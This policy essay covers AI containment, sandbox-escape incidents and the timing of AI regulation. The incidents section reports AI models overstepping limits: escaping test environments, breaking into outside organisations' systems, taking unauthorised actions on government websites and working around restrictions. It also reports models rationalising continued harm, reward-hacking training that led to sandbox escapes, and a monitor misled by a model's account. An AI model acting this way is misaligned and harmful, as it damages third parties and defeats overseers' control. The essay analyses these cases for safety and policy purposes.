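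Engineers can also build systems that are simple enough to analyse. Formal verification, which proves that a program has the properties its designers want, already helps to keep railways safe. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this but argue that the method can't extend to a superintelligence, which would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They are probably right about the whole system, but engineers might still verify the much smaller program that controls which messages leave the sandbox.

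One of the paper's own examples shows how far people can get with an undecidable problem. Busy beavers are tiny programs that write as many marks as possible before stopping, and no general procedure can identify them all. In 2016 mathematicians still suspected, but could not prove, that about forty programs with only five internal states ran for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state case and confirmed that the old record of 4,098 marks was the maximum. The collaborators needed methods that covered only the five-state programs, not every possible program.

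The same theorem applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a new phone app won't cause a disaster, yet people reasonably install apps. The researchers doubt that this confidence carries over to superintelligence, which is fair, since an app doesn't look for weaknesses in the phone. The more immediate difficulty is that nobody can write down a definition of harm for a detector to check. To reach their result, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a definition exists.

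### The incidents of 2026

Until July 2026 the debate about AI systems getting out of their test environments was mostly theoretical. By October, developers and a government institute had disclosed several cases.

| Disclosed | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July, by OpenAI | Models broke out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks |
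| 30 July, by Anthropic | Three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations | Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and later paused some training |
| 4 August, by the UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a test that deliberately included internet access | Anthropic planned a separate assessment |
| 9 September, by Anthropic | A fourth case of unauthorised access, dating from January | METR agreed to investigate all four |
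| 25 September, by OpenAI | Agents again escaped onto the internet | OpenAI paused its most capable models and blocked internet access |
| 9 October, by Anthropic | Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies | Anthropic suspended live internet access for internal evaluations |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Six of those runs, in three incidents, had led to real break-ins. In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional target, and the instructions said that it had no internet access. But the environment was online because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems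 during testing* (2026) calls a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was meant to be sealed and that its engineers believed was sealed, a kind of failure that may happen even when everyone follows the rules. Anthropic's models used access that people had left open, which careful checking can prevent.

In both cases the test had fewer safeguards than the finished product, because companies remove some during testing to measure everything a model can do. Anthropic later found that the safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. It concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

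The failures also went unnoticed for a long time. Two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusions when Anthropic contacted them, and the company had not yet reached the third. The earliest of these three incidents dated from April. A fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August because the first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them and found no other case as serious. The small number of break-ins is reassuring, but Anthropic was searching after the event and using its own AI.

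The October cases were much milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says they had minimal real-world effects. In one kind of case Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and in others it worked around a restriction. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. Some of the incidents happened while staff were using Claude for their own work, so stricter test environments alone would not have prevented all of them.

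Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for internal evaluations. This reflects an old trade-off between isolation and usefulness. Evaluators wanted internet access because it makes tests more realistic, and a model that behaves well on a closed network may behave differently on an open one. Without that access, testing is safer, but the company will learn less from some tests.

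### A second look at the causes

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Claude had said it was in a simulation, and the company largely took this at face value. Anthropic changed its mind by September, and now thinks the models were biased towards reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless about possible harm. It also says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

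The three models studied closely behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise and carried on. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued when researchers reran the episode from various points. Mythos 5 worried the researchers most. When they made it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

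Later models did better in a simulated version of the same situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A model that does this even 30% of the time still needs to be contained. Simulations may also be a poor guide to what a model would do in a real case.

Training seems to affect how much containment a model needs. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. When the company overhauled its real training environments in the spring, it found problems in more than 10% of them. Better training can thus reduce how often a model tries to get around its restrictions,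 though Anthropic doesn't think cheating explains every incident.

Automated gatekeepers have some of the same weaknesses as human ones. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents, but one type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's mistaken account of its situation. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

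### The European Commission's response

The incidents became the first real test of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies that build the strongest models to identify and limit the dangers those models create. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

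Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual sales. At the two companies' July rate of revenue, the maximum fines would total roughly $3 billion.

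It is uncertain whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both sets of incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers who dispute this are right, the Act has the same gap as a rule that covers only public release.

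### What containment can and can't reach

Containment is most useful while people are still learning what a new model can do. A good sandbox prevents many possible disasters and logs what the model did, so researchers can study a dangerous tendency before the public is exposed to it. Anthropic's review offers some evidence that sandboxes work when engineers set them up properly. In recent internal tests that used its own sandbox tools, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources it wasn't supposed to reach, although it did find faulty settings that models had used.

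Containment can also give people more time while AI systems are weaker than the people and programs guarding them. Such systems make clumsy mistakes that people can find and learn from, as they could in the 2026 incidents. This advantage shrinks as the models improve. A sandbox that held last year's model for ten thousand hours may have a flaw that only this year's model can find, so its record has to start again with each generation of models.

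Mass deployment removes most of the protection that containment provides. Customers want agents that can read their email, spend their money and change their files, and each of these permissions gives an agent a way to affect the world outside its containment. Even a safeguard that fails only once in a million tasks will fail about a hundred times a day if agents do a hundred million tasks a day. Most of those failures will be trivial, as the October cases were, but nobody can watch them all closely enough to notice a serious one.

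A sandbox also restricts only the developer that builds it, not a less careful company or a government project that connects its system to many others. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model without a sandbox, train away its safeguards and share copies, and the developer can't recall the copies. The same is true if the model is stolen, though fewer people may have it.

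Even perfect containment would leave open who controls the system. AI 2040's *Plan A* warns that if the companies do keep their AIs obedient, a tiny group of people, or just one person, might control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Stronger security around the model weights makes this more likely, because it also keeps everyone else out. *Plan A* also predicts that people won't keep effective control of superintelligent AIs if the race continues.

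An AI that does AI research may be both the most important system to contain and the hardest. It needs access to the company's code, chips and training runs, which a cautious engineer would keep from it. Its work also leaves the sandbox by design, because the code it writes becomes part of the next model. The company could have people check everything before using it. But if a task used to take a researcher eight hours and checking the AI's version takes four, the AI can make that work at most twice as fast, however quickly it finishes. Strict containment would therefore slow AI research, and a company in a close race would have the same reasons to abandon containment as any other slowdown.

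## Whether the responses could be in force in time

A company can tighten its own sandboxes within days, but a rule that also binds its rivals requires legislation or negotiation first. Most of the rules now under discussion will take effect too late to delay a superhuman AI researcher if one arrives in 2027, but governments have time to write the rules and correct their flaws if it arrives in the late 2030s.

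### Start dates

The dates below assume that each measure meets no serious obstacle.

| Response | Earliest realistic start | Does it slow development? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | November 2026 | By weeks | Running, by the company's own choice |
| White House Accord's audits | 31 December 2026 | No, testing only | Voluntary |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No, disclosure only | Law |
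| SB 27's cap and lag | 1 April 2027 | Yes | Bill, with the size of both limits still blank |
| SAFE AI Act's emergency orders | Mid-2027 | Could stop dangerous models | Discussion draft |
| Illinois's yearly audits | 2028 | No, testing only | Law |
| SAFE AI Act's other measures | End of 2028 | Could limit the pace | Discussion draft |
| Plan A agreement | 2029 | Yes | Proposal |

Neither of the two state laws in the table slows AI development. New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The laws would help a slowdown mainly by giving a later regulator some records to start from.

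The White House Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the government's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some. Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, but faces no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

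SB 27 has the most ambitious timetable of the bills. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, less than three months before the bill's cap and lag should start. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, so to start in April, SB 27 would have to pass as an urgency measure, which needs two thirds of both houses. The politics are fairly favourable, as Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that both the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, support new AI rules. However, this support does not commit either of them to signing SB 27, and legislators introduced more than a dozen other AI bills on the same day.

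The SAFE AI Act is further behind. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a draft in early December, and a new Congress meets in January. If Congress passed it by the middle of 2027, which would be quick, the measures with an 18-month delay would take effect around the end of 2028. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this delay the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, so it may be the most useful part of the bill.

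In Plan A, a scenario rather than a timetable, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. The AI Futures Project chose that year because a concrete scenario needs dates, and it describes even 2029 as "only in the nick of time".

### How often the milestone would come first

The next table compares four of these start dates with three forecasts. Forecasters gave probabilities for only a few dates, so the figures in between come from spreading each probability evenly over the months after the start of December 2026. This method is crude, because if the monthly chance rises as AI improves, the figures for the earliest dates should be lower.

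| Response | AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher arrives first | Erdil: AI better than any human expert arrives first | Expert panel: most panellists agree first that AGI exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 27's limits, April 2027 | 15–35% | 3% | Under 1% |
| Illinois audits, start of 2028 | Over 50% | 10% | 2% |
| SAFE AI Act's other measures, end of 2028 | Well over 50% | 20% | 3% |
| Plan A, end of 2029 | Well over 50% | 23% | 5% |

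For the first column, Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher is May 2027 and that the other authors' medians fall later that year. On those forecasts, Anthropic's delay, the Accord's audits and the RAISE Act would start in time, but none would slow research much. SB 27 would probably start in time too, if it passed as an urgency measure. The Illinois audits, most of the SAFE AI Act and Plan A would probably come too late.

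SB 27 would delay the milestone very little if it took effect just beforehand. Suppose the bill halves the speed of research. If the milestone is six weeks away when the bill takes effect, the remaining work takes twelve weeks, a delay of six weeks. If the milestone is nine months away, the delay is nine months. With only six weeks left, the bill would have to cut research to about a tenth of its speed to gain the year that Lifland and colleagues optimistically hope for. A late start could still slow progress after the milestone, where the lag is most effective.

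Under Erdil's forecast, each of these responses would probably start before the milestone, though the SAFE AI Act's slower measures would have a 20% chance of being late. That figure is at the high end of the range Erdil gave in the debate that Patel hosted, which was a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity over three years. For the years after 2028, the Plan A row also uses Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation, which is yet another milestone. Plan A would have a more than 75% chance of being in time, so for anyone who agrees with Erdil, politics is a greater obstacle than timing.

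The expert panel's forecast leaves time for every response in the table to come into force, since the Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply an overall chance of only about 20% that AGI arrives by 2039.

The three columns are forecasts of different events. The panel's AGI has to be on sale and widely recognised, so the last column is a poor guide to the deadline set by recursive self-improvement, which could begin inside one company years earlier. Erdil's milestone is a closer match. An AI better than any human expert would also be a superhuman AI researcher, so Erdil's chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 should be at least 20%, and it could be much higher. Only the first column is about the right milestone, and its forecasts come from a handful of people who have changed their minds a lot.

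### Two years either way

An error of two years would be ordinary. Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. But *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the same three forecasters had hardly changed their dates and felt somewhat more confident in them. The November update, twelve weeks later, moved Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman AI researcher about a year and a half earlier.

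If the AI Futures Project's present dates are two years too early, Kokotajlo's median becomes May 2029 and the other forecasters' medians fall later that year. SB 27 would then have about two years to work, and its independent checks of companies' reports, due in October 2028, would have begun. The SAFE AI Act's slower measures would start a few months before the milestone. A Plan A agreement in 2029 would have a roughly even chance of coming in time. The dates can't be two years too late, since the milestone would then have come in 2025. At worst, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive within weeks, and only an order or a company's own decision could come in time.

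The same error matters less for the other two forecasts. If Erdil's 20% chance belongs at the end of 2030 instead of the end of 2028, the chance that the SAFE AI Act's slower measures come too late falls to about 10%. His date can't move two years earlier, because the end of 2028 is only about two years away. For the expert panel, moving the date of the 20% chance from 2039 to 2037 raises the risk that Plan A comes too late from 5% to 6%, and moving it to 2041 lowers the risk to 4%.

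Small errors in the forecast matter to someone who accepts Kokotajlo's view, but not to someone who accepts the panel's. A government that gives both some credence should pay most attention to the next two years, when its choice of forecast most affects what it can still do.

### Planning without a date

Governments often prepare for events whose probability nobody can agree on. Sarma and colleagues give the example of military planning for a war over Taiwan. Planners ask whether the war is plausible, whether it would matter and whether it would require preparation, and then they work out what to do. The review recommends treating AGI forecasts similarly, as scenarios to prepare for instead of dates to plan around.

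It also recommends naming triggers in advance, meaning observable events that would make planners reconsider. Two examples are AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first may be close. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the best models will be able to finish two-week tasks around March 2027, though only about half the time.

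Sarma and colleagues warn against making such triggers automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, and no single success changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to choose beforehand, and people argue about what they mean once AI has crossed them. That is a fair description of the past, but responses take time to come into force, so a trigger is much more useful if the response has already been prepared. If a trigger in March 2027 only prompted Congress to start drafting a law that takes 18 months to come into force, the law would take effect in September 2028 at the earliest, even if Congress passed it the same day.

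Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base safety and security rules on what AI can do in tests, and would assume the shorter plausible timelines. Help for displaced workers could wait for signs of displacement in the labour market, but work on the programmes that provide it would have to start earlier, because better unemployment insurance and retraining take years of legislative and administrative work.

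### Too early or too late

The usual argument for preparing now is that being late costs more than being early. A simple calculation shows how far it goes. Let *p* be the chance that the milestone arrives before a later start would be ready. Suppose that unnecessary early action costs 1 unit, that being late costs *L* units, and that acting now would avoid that whole loss. Acting now is worthwhile when

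*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × 1.

*L* must be greater than 4 at Erdil's 20%, and greater than about 32 at the panel's 3%. If early action would avoid only a tenth of the loss, both thresholds become ten times higher. Many people would still put *L* well above either threshold for an irreversible loss of control.

However, almost any precaution passes this test if the disaster is bad enough. Sarma and colleagues also object that the argument could justify "almost any level of precautionary spending". The downsides of acting early are easy to underestimate because many are never seen, such as the research that a rule discouraged. Badly written limits could also weaken defensive uses of AI, such as finding flaws in software before criminals do.

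Acting early can also lock in a bad rule. In June 2026, a draft federal bill would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Had Congress passed it that month, it could have blocked a state law like SB 27 until mid-2029, two years after Kokotajlo's median. In October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a leaked draft bill Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers would make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim also argued that passing the bill could forestall stronger regulation later.

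These are good reasons to oppose weak laws that displace stronger ones, but much weaker reasons to wait. Congress could leave out any clause that displaces stronger laws, as all three current federal proposals do, and legislators can give a law an expiry date.

Erdil's objection, that it is too early to pause, is harder to answer by drafting the law better. Patel gave the episode the subtitle "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Bostrom likewise warned that an early pause could use up support for a later one. A successful early slowdown would make this worse, because the superhuman AI researcher wouldn't arrive in 2027 and many people would conclude that the forecast was wrong. This is a serious argument against a long pause now, but a weaker one against building the means to pause, which costs far less and requires less of the public.

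### Steps that take weeks and steps that take years

The American government could act within weeks if it chose to. A temporary pause needs almost no preparation, though Lifland and colleagues think preparing would make a slowdown less burdensome and more effective. In June, a single government order made Anthropic suspend two models for everyone. Inspectors could also start counting declared chips and interviewing employees straight away.

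Other steps take longer, such as training auditors to enforce a lag, learning to measure monthly risk and developing secure processors to monitor chips. Governments can't speed these up much by spending more at the last minute, so these are the steps to begin first, even for someone who thinks Erdil or the panel is right. An emergency pause can wait for a trigger, provided a law already specifies who may order it and on what evidence.

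Diplomacy can follow the same pattern. In July 1963, after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It came into force that October. They could move so quickly because they had been negotiating since 1958 and finally left out underground tests, which would have been the hardest to verify.
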